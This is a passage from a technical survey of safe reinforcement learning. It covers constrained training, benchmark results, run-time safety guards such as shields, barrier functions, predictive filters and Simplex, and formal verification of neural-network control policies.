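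For the delivery robot, the result depends on whether the cost builds up gradually or comes all at once. If reward and cost build up evenly along the route, the robot can drive fast for the first quarter, until it has used up its cost budget, and slowly for the rest. It then earns 7 at a cost of 1 in every run, which matches the mixture's average reward without any run exceeding the budget. If the cost comes all at once, say from one risky crossing, the fast route is never acceptable and the robot can earn at most 6.

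Sootla and colleagues prove that if the penalty is infinite and the best policy has a finite cost, that policy stays within budget with probability 1 and performs as well as any other policy that does. Software has to use a finite penalty, and they also prove that the best achievable value approaches the infinite-penalty value as the penalty grows. This second result assumes bounded costs, a closed and bounded range of actions, and dynamics without sudden jumps. Neither result guarantees that a neural network will find the best policy.

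The researchers trained each method with five random seeds and tested each policy on 100 runs. On a pendulum swing-up task, every Sauté RL run stayed within budget, while the Lagrangian methods and CPO each had runs that exceeded it. On a double pendulum, the Lagrangian method and CPO met the limit on average, but used little of the budget from some starting positions and a lot from others. On a harder navigation task, a few Sauté RL runs also broke the limit. Raising its penalty from 0 to 100 reduced such failures on the double pendulum, but raising it to 10,000 brought some back, which the researchers attribute to numerical problems.

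Sauté RL does not address violations during training. A follow-up, *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022), adjusts the starting budget as training proceeds to reduce these violations. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) reviews later work on the smallest budget a policy can meet and on how hard it is to compute a policy for limits that apply at every step.

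### Learning from records under a budget

Constrained offline learning applies the same ideas to recorded decisions. The program estimates reward and cost from the records and trains a policy on r − λc, adjusting λ until the estimated cost is within the limit. It cannot check that estimate by running the new policy.

Suppose the fast policy's average cost of 4 comes from a cost of 40 in one run out of ten. If the records contain only five fast runs, there is a 59 percent chance that all five were free of cost (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). The estimated cost is then 0, the penalty weight falls to 0, and training picks the fast policy for every run. Common remedies are to keep the policy close to what people did in the records, or to add a margin to the estimated cost of rarely recorded actions. Both reduce reward somewhat, and neither can detect a hazard that doesn't appear in the data.

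Training makes errors in cost estimates worse because it favors actions that appear to have high reward and low cost, including those whose cost is underestimated. In *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026) found this underestimation even in methods that reuse old data but can still run new trials. Where costs were rare, they considered it a bigger obstacle than how the method explores.

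*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model on recorded histories of other programs learning under budgets. Adding a penalty lowered the mean cost in every simulated environment except the one with a four-legged robot, where the cost rose. In a car-navigation task, a penalty that adapted as the model ran lowered the violation rate by 0.023 compared with a fixed penalty, but it also lowered the reward.

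### Benchmark results

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gave the field a shared set of tests. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, describes 18 simulated environments in which a robot must reach a goal, press buttons or push a box while avoiding hazards such as fragile vases and moving objects. The layout changes at random before every run, so a policy cannot memorise a safe path. The researchers trained each method three times per environment and scaled the results so that PPO, a standard training method with no constraint, scores 1.

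| Method | Reward | Cost above the limit | Cost per step during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO with a price on cost | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO (a related method) with a price on cost | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

CPO had a worse safety record than the two Lagrangian methods despite its stronger theoretical guarantee, which the researchers called surprising. Achiam co-wrote both the CPO paper and the comparison. The Lagrangian methods removed more than 97 percent of the excess cost but lost at least two-thirds of the reward. They also incurred about a quarter of PPO's cost during training, which would matter a great deal on a real machine.

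Results from 2026 are better, though on similar tasks. *CSPO* compares 12 methods on nine tasks with a cost budget of 25. The table gives the reward and cost of three of these methods on the four navigation tasks.

| Task | CSPO: reward, cost | PPO with a price: reward, cost | CPO: reward, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, buttons | 0.70, 23.4 | 0.52, 25.8 | 0.85, 33.3 |
| Car, goal | 27.1, 24.0 | 27.7, 26.8 | 26.7, 27.4 |
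| Point robot, buttons | 10.2, 24.4 | 9.1, 24.1 | 7.0, 25.0 |
| Point robot, goal | 23.8, 23.7 | 21.8, 22.0 | 22.6, 26.9 |

CSPO kept its cost under 25 on all nine tasks, while PPO with a cost penalty exceeded 25 on four. However, these costs are interquartile means, which drop the highest and lowest quarters of the values before averaging. This is a sensible way to compare rewards across noisy training runs, but it leaves out the highest costs, which matter most for safety.

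Li and colleagues gave their method, COX-Q, smaller cost budgets of 5 on walking and running tasks and 10 on navigation tasks. Its test costs fell to nearly zero on the walking and running tasks. On the navigation tasks, its costs exceeded the limit early in training and then settled below it. They also trained it to drive in simulated traffic, with a budget of 0.01 and a cost of 10 for a collision, for leaving the road or for a serious traffic violation. In 2,000 test runs per scenario, the car collided 99 times while overtaking, 12 times at an intersection and 21 times at a T-junction, compared with 194, 33 and 55 times under a plain Lagrangian method.

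COX-Q cut collisions by roughly half or more, but its cost stayed far above the budget. In the overtaking tests, 103 runs ended in a collision or off the road, which put the average cost at about 0.5 per run before discounting, about 50 times the budget. Li and colleagues had set the budget near zero to push the cost as low as possible, and they note that cars in this simulator change lanes instantly and without signalling. Training caused between 1,123 and 1,794 unsafe events per scenario. The driving results come from one training run per method, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

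### Is it worth constraining the training?

The main argument for training under a constraint is that a policy can learn to avoid situations from which it would need rescuing. In the earlier example of a filling tank, closing the valve at 90 cm was already too late. A policy penalized for overflows during training can learn to slow the flow well before that point. A guard added afterwards to a policy trained only for speed would have to step in repeatedly, with little room left to act. Ray and colleagues add that an engineer can state an acceptable level of cost in advance, but can't tell which penalty weight will produce it without running the training.

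Critics of constrained learning point out that someone still has to write the cost function, and that a mistake there is as dangerous as a mistake in the reward. Ray and colleagues acknowledge this risk but answer that programs can learn costs from human judgements, just as they learn rewards. They also conjecture that prohibitions will carry over between tasks better than goals do, since a rule against hitting people applies whatever the robot is building.

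A more serious objection is that training a policy under a constraint does not guarantee that it will satisfy the constraint in any single run, or in an environment that has changed since training. *Learning When to Act* (2026) trains policies to decide how long a controller can wait before its next update. With a penalty on predicted violations and a budget of 0.01, the best policy for a simulated quadrotor had a violation rate of 35 percent, and the final one had 59 percent. On another task, balancing a pole on a cart, many runs of the final policy ended early in failure, which the average cost did not reveal. When the software overrode the policy's choice instead of penalizing it, the violation rate was zero by construction.

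Defenders have partial answers to both halves of the objection. For single runs, they can include the remaining budget in the state, as Sootla and colleagues do, though this makes the policy more cautious. For changed environments, Ni and Kamgarpour train in simulation on many versions of a task, learning one policy that is safe in all of them and others that perform better in particular versions. In the real environment, their algorithm starts with the safe policy and gradually mixes in the others as it gathers data. Ni and Kamgarpour prove that, with high probability, every policy the algorithm tries there meets the limit on expected cost. The proof assumes that the real task comes from the same distribution as the simulated ones and that one policy is safe in all of them with a margin, so a delivery robot trained only on dry and wet pavements would have no such guarantee on ice.

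Where one bad run can kill someone, a policy trained under a constraint therefore still needs a guard to check each action.

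## Guards that check actions at run time

A guard has to reject a dangerous action while a safe alternative still exists. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle 50 m away and can brake at 5 m/s². Stopping from a speed v takes v²/(2 × 5) metres, so the car needs 40 m. The policy chooses a new acceleration every half second, and the guard calculates where each choice would leave the car.

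If the car accelerates at 2 m/s² for half a second, it covers 10.25 m and reaches 21 m/s. It then has 39.75 m left but needs 44.1 m to stop, so the guard blocks the acceleration. If the car coasts instead, it covers 10 m and has exactly the 40 m it needs to stop. The guard allows this, but can then allow only full braking.

Now suppose the sensor reads 50 m when the obstacle is really 45 m away. The guard's arithmetic is still correct, but it uses the wrong distance. Coasting leaves only 35 m for braking, and the car hits the obstacle at about 7 m/s with its brakes fully on.

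The four main designs for guards differ in what they calculate in advance and in what they do when the policy outputs an unsafe action.

### Shields

A *shield* is a guard that software computes before deployment from a temporal-logic rule and a model of what the environment can do. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a 100-litre hot-water tank. Up to 1 litre a second flows out, and an open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each switch.

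The software combines the rule and the model into a game. At each step, the environment picks any water level that the model allows, and the controller then opens or closes the valve. The controller loses if it breaks the rule. For the tank, the game has 602 states. The software finds all the states from which the controller can always avoid losing, whatever the environment does. These states form an invariant set. The shield permits an action only if it is certain to lead to a state in this set. It stops the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres.

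Some shields give the policy a list of safe actions before it chooses, while others replace an unsafe choice with a safe one. When no action is free of risk, designers can use a probabilistic shield. The tool in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes the risk of every action in every state and hides actions whose risk exceeds a threshold, such as 1 percent.

A shield's size depends on the number of states in the rule multiplied by the number in the model, so it can become very large. Shields suit problems that engineers can reduce to a few discrete quantities, such as a valve position and a rounded water level.

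### Control barrier functions

A *control barrier function* h measures the remaining safety margin. It is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. For the car, a natural choice is the distance that would remain after full braking, h = d − v²/10, where d is the distance to the obstacle in metres and v is the car's speed in m/s. At 50 m and 20 m/s, h is 10 m.

Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, require every action u in state x to satisfy

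ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

where ḣ is the rate at which the margin changes, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The margin may shrink quickly while it is large, but only slowly when it is small, and not at all once it reaches zero. At each step the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

choose u to minimise ½‖u − k(x)‖² subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

where k(x) is the action that the policy proposes. If the proposal satisfies the inequality, the filter leaves it alone. Otherwise the filter picks the closest action that does.

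For the car, ḣ = −v − va/5, where a is the acceleration. At 20 m/s, this equals −20 − 4a. With α(h) = 2h, the condition is −20 − 4a ≥ −20, so a can be at most 0. The policy outputs 2 m/s², and the filter reduces it to 0. With the more conservative α(h) = h, the highest permitted acceleration is −2.5 m/s², so the car already has to brake gently. Full braking keeps the margin constant, so the car always has at least one action that satisfies the condition.

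Ames and colleagues prove that any sufficiently smooth controller that obeys the inequality keeps the system in the safe set, but the proof assumes continuous time. With α(h) = 3h, the filter would allow an acceleration of 2 m/s² at this instant, which is harmless if the filter recalculates almost continuously. If the car held that acceleration for half a second, it could no longer stop in time.

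Making the smallest correction at each step can lead to more correction in total. Autenrieb and Spiller (2026), in *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go*, trained a network to estimate how much later correction an action would require. In simulated collision avoidance from 100 new starting points, their filter needed about half as much total correction as an ordinary one. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, describe how a filter can also make a stable system go round in circles or settle in the wrong place, such as in front of an obstacle it should have driven around.

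### Predictive safety filters

A *predictive safety filter* lets the policy act only if it can find a complete escape plan for afterwards. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, have the filter search at every step for a series of actions u₀, u₁, …, u_{N−1} that

minimises ‖u₀ − u_policy‖

while every predicted state and action stays within its limits and the last state lies in a *terminal safe set*. In that set, a simple controller that engineers already know can keep the system safe indefinitely. The filter carries out u₀ and stores the rest of the plan. If it finds no new plan at the next step, it continues with the stored one, and the simple controller takes over at the end.

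For the car, the terminal safe set is being stopped short of the obstacle. If the policy outputs acceleration, no escape plan exists, so the filter substitutes coasting, the nearest action that has one. The plan is to coast for half a second and then brake for four seconds, which uses exactly 50 m. If the policy outputs coasting again at the next step, the filter overrides it and brakes as planned.

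With an exact model, this filter keeps the system safe at every step, provided the system starts with a valid plan. Wabersich and Zeilinger extend the method to uncertain models by surrounding the predicted path with a widening region that contains the true path with a chosen probability. They then tighten the limits on the predicted path so that the whole region stays within the original limits. They tested this on a simulated pendulum. In a later paper, *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021), they warn that even small departures from the model can make such a filter fail. They add a second optimisation problem that always has a solution and steers the system back to states where the original filter works.

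### The Simplex design

The *Simplex* design takes control away from the policy, rather than adjusting its action, and gives it to a simpler controller that engineers trust. A Simplex system has a high-performance controller, a trusted controller and a decision module that switches between them. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) explains that the module returns control to the high-performance controller once the system is safe and stable. Crenshaw (2008) traces the idea to Lui Sha's 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity".

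Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built a run-time guard for a real pendulum that a motor has to keep upright. The policy is a small neural network, and the trusted controller is a standard linear formula. The state x consists of two angles and two rotation speeds. They calculated a matrix P such that the trusted controller can recover from any state with xᵀPx < 1. The monitor switches to the trusted controller when xᵀPx reaches 1, and back to the policy only when it falls below 0.1. This gap prevents rapid switching back and forth.

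A Simplex monitor should test the predicted next state as well as the current one. At 50 m from the obstacle, the car can still stop, so a monitor that checked only the current state would let it accelerate. Half a second later, the trusted controller would take over too late, and the car would hit the obstacle at about 6.6 m/s. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that their pendulum needs such a prediction for a full guarantee. They left it out because timing was tight and their estimate of the recoverable region was cautious. The problem never occurred in their experiments.

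| Design | Prepared in advance | Response when the car asks for 2 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Shield | Set of safe actions for every modelled state | Offers or substitutes a safe action, such as coasting |
| Control barrier function, α(h) = 2h | Formula for the safety margin | Reduces the acceleration to 0 |
| Predictive safety filter | Model and terminal safe set | Coasts, with a stored plan to brake |
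| Simplex | Trusted controller and the region it can recover from | Hands over to the trusted controller, which brakes |

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, note that filters that solve an optimisation problem at every step can make the commands chatter, while a Simplex system lets the policy act only within the trusted controller's certified region. If engineers can certify only a small region, the policy will be switched off much of the time.

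### Tests on real machines

*Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed recent hardware results. It applies a barrier-function filter to learned policies for a robot arm and a walking humanoid. The humanoid's policy had already been trained to respect limits on joint position and torque. The table gives violations per second on the real humanoid for the policy alone and for two versions of the filter. The torque version stays as close as possible to the policy's motor torques, and the acceleration version stays as close as possible to the accelerations those torques would cause.

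| Limit | Policy alone | Torque version | Acceleration version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint position | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint speed | 1.05 | 0.80 | 1.32 |
| Motor torque | 8.97 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10.04 | 0.80 | 1.32 |

Total violations fell by 92 percent with the better version, but nearly all of that improvement was in torque, which software can also cap directly. Speed-limit violations fell by only a quarter with that version and rose with the other. In simulation, both versions eliminated every violation. The researchers link the difference between the simulated and real results to modelling errors and to delays in estimating outside forces. The real robot's mass differed from the manufacturer's model by more than 8 kg, and the researchers' corrected model was still imperfect.

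The filter did not measurably reduce the arm's performance. The arm moved back and forth between two points 200 mm apart, and statistical tests showed that the filter changed its path by less than 0.5 mm. When the researchers started the arm from an unfamiliar position, the unfiltered policy exceeded a joint limit and triggered an emergency shutdown, while both filtered versions stayed within the limits.

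For the humanoid, the researchers measured performance loss only in simulation, because falls could damage the robot. In 200 trials at high commanded speed, the policy lasted a median of 2.6 seconds before a fall or serious violation without the filter, and 3.0 or 3.1 seconds with it. Capping torque alone made no difference in these trials, so the filter did more than limit torque.

Other hardware tests are smaller or give fewer figures. In *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026), a person drove a real vehicle around an oval track while a filter corrected the commands. The filter changed the steering by up to 0.6 radians (about 34 degrees) and kept the vehicle on the track when the driver misjudged a turn. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) tested filters that work from camera images. In a task where a car had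 to avoid obstacles, the policy alone avoided collisions in 41 percent of runs, and the paper's filter made corrections 45 percent smaller than those of a comparison filter. The paper also tested its filter on a real robot arm.

Nesti and colleagues tested a wheeled rover in a corridor. Its guard lowers the speed limit in two stages as obstacles get closer, and then stops the rover. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of it, the guard issued a stop command within 100 milliseconds. The researchers made the side zones smaller than the front zone because larger ones would have caused many needless stops in a corridor two metres wide.

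A complete record would also include the *intervention rate*, the share of steps at which the guard changes the action. Without it, readers can't tell whether a test run was safe because the policy behaved well or because the guard often corrected it. Muraccioli and colleagues report how far their filter moved the humanoid's torques, an average of 2.6 newton-metres for the torque version and 12.4 for the other, but not how often. A figure is available for the I-24 signs, where guards overrode the policy at least 2 percent of the time.

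### "The guard is verified, so the policy need not be"

This argument is attractive because a guard is usually far simpler than a neural network. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that a shield's guarantee does not depend on how the learning program works internally. But the argument holds only if the guard has accurate information about the state, its model bounds what can happen, its constraint covers the hazard, it responds in time, and a safe fallback exists.

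The car with the faulty distance reading violates the first premise. The best remedy is to add a margin for the worst error, as in the earlier pedestrian example. If errors can reach 5 m, the guard should treat a reading of 50 m as 45 m and brake at once. A guard can also have its own sensors. Nesti and colleagues' rover guard uses only laser distance measurements, while the policy's side of the system also handles the camera. Neither remedy helps with an obstacle that the guard's own sensors miss. Simulation studies often leave out sensor errors. In Yan, Cui and colleagues' *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (2026), for example, the software reads other vehicles' positions directly from the simulator.

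The second premise fails on a wet road. If the car can brake at only 4 m/s², it needs 50 m to stop, and half a second of coasting before braking leads to a crash at about 9 m/s. The proof behind a shield does not cover such cases, because in the game that Alshiekh and colleagues solve, any environment behaviour outside the model counts as a win for the shield.

Defenders can answer that a guard needs only a cautious bound, such as the worst braking on any permitted road, rather than an accurate model. Barrier functions also give some protection against small errors, because the inequality that keeps the system in the safe set also drives it back if noise pushes it out. If no reliable bound is available, software can learn one. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that estimates the model from experience, assumes the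 worst within the remaining uncertainty, and recomputes the shield every 1,000 training runs. Early in training, though, such a shield is based on little data.

Whether a learned safety margin is large enough can depend on the policy. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) held a margin fixed and measured how often it covered the model's errors under different trained policies. The share ranged from 0.3 to 95 percent. Each policy takes the system to different states, and a margin that fits one set of states may not fit another. A guard with such a margin therefore can't be verified once for all policies and needs a new check for each one. A bound that holds in every state the system could reach would avoid this, but it would make the guard much more cautious.

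The third premise concerns hazards that nobody wrote down. In the high-speed humanoid simulations, the filter eliminated every joint and collision violation, but every filtered run ended in a fall. The constraints did not require the robot to stay upright. Similarly, a simulated quadrotor in the Koopman paper never broke the limits that had barriers, but broke others on 12.6 percent of steps. Such gaps are easier to find and fix in a guard than in a network, because the guard's rules are short enough for people to read and engineers can add one without retraining the policy. Until someone finds the gap, however, protection against that hazard depends on the policy.

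The fourth premise is that outputs arrive on time. If a guard responds a quarter of a second late, a car moving at 20 m/s travels another 5 m, the same distance it lost to the faulty sensor. On the pendulum, the policy could take up to 3.98 of the 4 milliseconds available to produce its output. The best response is to design the system to handle late outputs. Nesti and colleagues run the monitor and the trusted controller in a separate, protected part of the computer, and the monitor also checks that the policy's outputs keep arriving. Predictive filters require heavier calculations, which remain a problem, but the filters are getting faster. The one on the oval track took about 3 milliseconds. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports much less computation than conventional predictive filters in benchmark tasks, though it leaves real-world use to future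 work.

The fifth premise can fail because constraints can conflict. In Muraccioli and colleagues' simulations of uneven ground, the optimisation problem had no solution about 5 percent of the time with the torque version and 11 percent with the other version. A well-designed guard tries to prevent this by keeping the system in an invariant set, where a safe action always exists. This works only if the calculation of the set accounts for every constraint and every disturbance, such as a rock under the robot's foot.

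*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes a guard's purpose as restricting the learned controller's authority to times when the supporting assumptions hold. If engineers can show that all five premises hold for a particular limit, they don't need to verify the policy for that limit. They still need evidence about the policy for everything else, including how often it will bring the system close to violating those assumptions.

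### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping makes the car in the example safe, but a car that stops in a fast motorway lane is still in danger, and a patient whose drug pump stops may be in more danger than before. Similarly, an interlock that shuts down plant equipment at a fixed limit works only if shutdown is safe. The guard therefore has to check stopping or shutting down like any other action, because each carries its own risks.

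Suppose a drug keeps a patient's blood pressure at 70 mmHg and the lower limit is 60. If the pump stops, the pressure falls by 2 mmHg a minute and reaches the limit after five minutes. If a nurse needs eight minutes to arrive, "stop and call a nurse" is not a safe fallback. "Keep the last steady dose and call a nurse" may be safe if the pressure falls by less than 10 mmHg in those eight minutes. The fallback's guarantee then holds only for a limited time, and someone has to be available before that time ends.

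The pendulum is a simpler case of the same problem. Cutting the motor would let the pole fall, so the fallback is a second controller that keeps it balanced. Predictive filters can handle such systems too, because the terminal safe set need not be a standstill. Wabersich and Zeilinger suggest using regions around stable steady states. For the patient, such a state could be one in which a maintenance dose holds blood pressure in range. This requires a good model of the steady state, but a patient's condition can change within the hour.

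One fallback may not suit every situation. Jäger and colleagues give a mobile robot several trusted controllers, calculate at run time where each can recover, and switch between them. A car might similarly brake in its lane, pull onto the shoulder, or continue slowly to the next exit. Both the individual fallbacks and the method for choosing between them need evidence of safety.

Sometimes every action available to a guard breaks a limit. Muraccioli and colleagues tried two responses for when their humanoid's optimisation problem had no solution. One made the joints resist motion, and the other returned control to the policy with a cap on its torque. Neither kept the robot going significantly longer than the other, and the second relies on the policy that the guard is meant to restrain. The researchers suggest ranking the limits in future versions, so that avoiding a collision would come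 before respecting a motor's speed limit. For a patient, doctors might have to decide whether preventing low blood pressure matters more than preventing a racing heart. They have to make that judgement when they specify the guard, because there will be no time to consult them while it is running.

### Training with the guard in place

A policy trained without a guard may perform poorly once engineers add one, because it has never experienced the guard's corrections. *FAITH* (2026) tested this by removing the effects of its guard, a filter, from the training simulation. The policy's reward fell because it no longer adapted to the filter. Safety also got slightly worse, possibly because the policy proposed more unsafe actions.

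A guard can also make learning safer and faster. In Alshiekh and colleagues' simulated driving task, the car with a shield learned faster and never crashed, while the car without one was still crashing at the end of training. The shielded and unshielded water-tank controllers both found the best policy, but the shielded one took much less time. In theory, an ideal guard blocks only actions after which a disturbance could force a violation. It removes no policy that is safe against every modelled disturbance, so the best guarded policy is as good as the best of those. Real guards fall short of this ideal. For complex simulated robots, *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) had to use neural networks that approximate a perfect filter. These networks reduced violations during training but came without formal guarantees.

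When a guard replaces an action, the learning program needs a rule for which action to credit with the result. Suppose the policy proposes accelerating, the guard makes the car coast instead, and the car earns a reward. Crediting the proposal teaches the policy that proposing to accelerate is acceptable, while crediting only coasting teaches it nothing about the proposal. According to the Koopman paper, the second approach is flawed because it updates the policy using value estimates for actions those estimates were never trained on. A third option is to penalise the proposal, and one of that paper's methods needed such a penalty to train reliably.

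Without a penalty for unsafe proposals, a policy can come to depend on the guard. The car might learn to request full acceleration all the time, since the guard will always brake for it. It would not crash in tests, but it would approach every obstacle with no margin, so a 5 m sensor error would cause a crash every time. A policy that had learned to brake earlier would often avoid a crash despite the same error. For this reason, Alshiekh and colleagues say their corrective shields must stay on after training, even if training penalised unsafe proposals.

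*Who Earns the Safety?* (2026) argues that a policy can do well on the usual measures, reward and violations after filtering, without having learned anything about safety. It sets a limit on interventions during training and increases the penalty for corrections whenever the policy exceeds that limit, as in the Lagrangian method. Engineers can check whether a policy depends on the guard by recording how often the guard intervenes and by running the policy in a simulator with the guard switched off.

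## Formal proofs about learned policies

When a guard's assumptions fail, safety depends on the policy. A *formal proof* about a policy covers every input in a stated set, including untested ones. The aim is to show that policy π satisfies specification φ, which Goodall and colleagues write as π ⊨ φ.

An invented policy for a water tank is small enough to check by hand. Its input x is the water level in centimetres above a target, and its output u is the rate, in centimetres a minute, at which the level should change:

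u = 2·relu(x − 1) − relu(x + 1)

Here relu(z), a function used in many neural networks, equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The property to prove is that the policy never adds water when the level is 0 to 2 cm above the target, which means u ≤ 0 for every x from 0 to 2.

### Bounding a network's outputs

The simplest method, *interval arithmetic*, carries the lowest and highest possible values through the network. If x lies between 0 and 2, relu(x − 1) lies between 0 and 1, and relu(x + 1) lies between 1 and 3. The output therefore lies between 0 − 3 = −3 and 2 − 1 = 1. An upper bound of 1 neither proves nor disproves the property. The true range is −2 to −1. The upper bound is too high because it combines relu(x − 1) = 1, which needs x = 2, with relu(x + 1) = 1, which needs x = 0.

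Splitting the inputs at x = 1 fixes this. Between 0 and 1, the first relu is always 0, so u lies between −2 and −1. Between 1 and 2, the first relu lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 2 and 3, so u lies between −3 and 0. In both halves u is never positive, which completes the proof.

Tighter bounds require more pieces. With pieces of width w, the upper bound for this policy is −1 + w, so halving the error doubles the number of pieces. Halving the width along every input multiplies the number of pieces by 32 for a network with five inputs and by 4,096 for one with 12. Software can instead split on whether each ReLU is on or off, but 300 undecided neurons could give 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) note in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every network.

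Modern tools reduce the splitting by enclosing each relu between two straight lines. For x from 0 to 2, relu(x − 1) lies between (x − 1)/2 and x/2, and relu(x + 1) is exactly x + 1. Substituting the upper line gives u ≤ x − (x + 1) = −1, and the lower line gives u ≥ (x − 1) − (x + 1) = −2. Because the x terms cancel, these bounds match the true range without any splitting. In larger networks there are usually gaps between the bounds and the true range, so the tools adjust the slopes of the lines and split where the bounds are still too loose.

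### Reachable states

*Reachability analysis* examines what happens when the policy acts repeatedly, which bounds on one output do not show. It starts from a set of states, bounds the policy's actions, calculates every state that could follow, and repeats this up to a chosen time, the *horizon*.

Suppose the tank policy acts every half minute, so the next level is x + u/2. The level starts between 0 and 2 cm and must stay between −1.5 and 2 cm. After one step, the true levels range from −0.5 to 1.5 cm. A method that adds the two intervals gets −1 to 1.5 cm, because it pairs x = 0 with u = −2, an action the policy takes only at x = 1. After the second step, the true range has shrunk to −0.75 to 0.75 cm, but the calculated range has grown to −2 to 1.5 cm and crosses the lower limit, so the method cannot prove that the policy is safe, even though it is.

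Better tools record which action goes with which state, using shapes more flexible than boxes. They also divide the set of starting states and follow each part separately. Small errors still build up over many steps, so proofs over long horizons are difficult.

### Barrier certificates

A *barrier certificate* avoids the horizon. It is a function B that meets three conditions:

- B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state
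- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state
- if B(x) ≤ 0, then B(x′) ≤ 0, where x′ is the next state under the policy

The system can then never reach an unsafe state. For the tank, B(x) = (x + 1)(x − 2) meets these conditions. It is zero or negative exactly when x is between −1 and 2, and from any such level the policy leads to a level between −1 and 1.5. Checking one step from all these levels therefore proves safety for all time. Here the policy's own action must be safe, whereas the control barrier functions in run-time filters require only that some safe action exists.

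Finding B is the hard part. Researchers often train a second neural network to serve as B and then try to prove that it meets the conditions. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes a competition that included a set of 12 such problems, called cersyve. The systems have two to six state variables, and the conditions must hold throughout a bounded state space. Three tools settled all 12 problems, proving six certificates and refuting six. A refuted certificate does not show that the policy is unsafe, since a different function might still work.

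### Probabilistic model checking

If a system has some unavoidable chance of failure, *probabilistic model checking* calculates that chance in a model with finitely many states. Let p_k(s) be the probability of reaching an unsafe state within k steps from state s. It is 1 if s is already unsafe. Otherwise p₀(s) = 0, and

p_k(s) = Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) p_{k−1}(s′)

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′ and π(s) is the policy's action.

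Suppose a tank's level is normal, high or overflowing. Under the policy, a normal level has a 1 percent chance of becoming high each minute. A high level has a 0.1 percent chance of overflowing in the next minute and otherwise returns to normal. The chance of an overflow within 1,000 minutes is then about 1 percent, and with no time limit an overflow is certain. If the real chance that a high level overflows in the next minute is 0.2 percent, the chance of an overflow within 1,000 minutes roughly doubles.

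The calculation is exact for the model, apart from rounding, and adding an automaton extends it to rules about behaviour over time. As with shields, the weakness is the size of the model. Six sensor readings with 100 levels each already give 10¹² states, and any coarser model needs its own justification.

### Aircraft advisories and the verification competitions

Aircraft collision avoidance has long been the standard test. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues published ten properties for ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft when to turn. Each network has 300 neurons, five inputs and five possible advisories. Each query originally took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools running on graphics processors settled all 186 queries with a limit of 116 seconds per query. They proved 139 and refuted 47 by finding a *counterexample*, an input that breaks the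 property. These properties concern single advisories, so proving them does not show that two aircraft stay apart.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 sets of problems. By 2026, the competition had grown to 11 teams and 30 sets. That year's winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second. It settled 3,108 queries and had no wrong answers.

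Other tools were less reliable. The one in fourth place gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Wrong proofs are especially hard to catch, because a proof covers infinitely many inputs, while a counterexample can be checked by running the network once. On 200 queries about image classifiers, a tool called ACT reported a proof every time, while the overall winner reported 123. Nobody found a counterexample, but the problem's designers had removed most queries with easily found counterexamples. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other queries, so its 200 reported proofs deserve some suspicion. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that separate software can check.

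### Proofs about closed loops

Proofs about a policy together with the system it controls are still limited to small networks. The 2026 closed-loop competition described by Sasaki and colleagues used 12 problems, and no controller had more than about 1,000 neurons. Sasaki and colleagues name reinforcement learning as the training method for only two of the problems, spacecraft docking and robot navigation. Many of the other controllers were trained to copy an existing one.

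| System | Starting states | Horizon | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car following another car | Gap of 79 to 100 m, each speed within a 0.2 m/s range | 5 s | Four tools proved a safe distance |
| Drone holding its altitude | Positions and velocities within 0.4 of zero | 5 s | Two tools proved it, and a third succeeded only from a range 100 times narrower in each dimension |
| Cart balancing a pole | Small offsets from upright | 10 s | One tool proved it from a range 40 percent as wide in each dimension |
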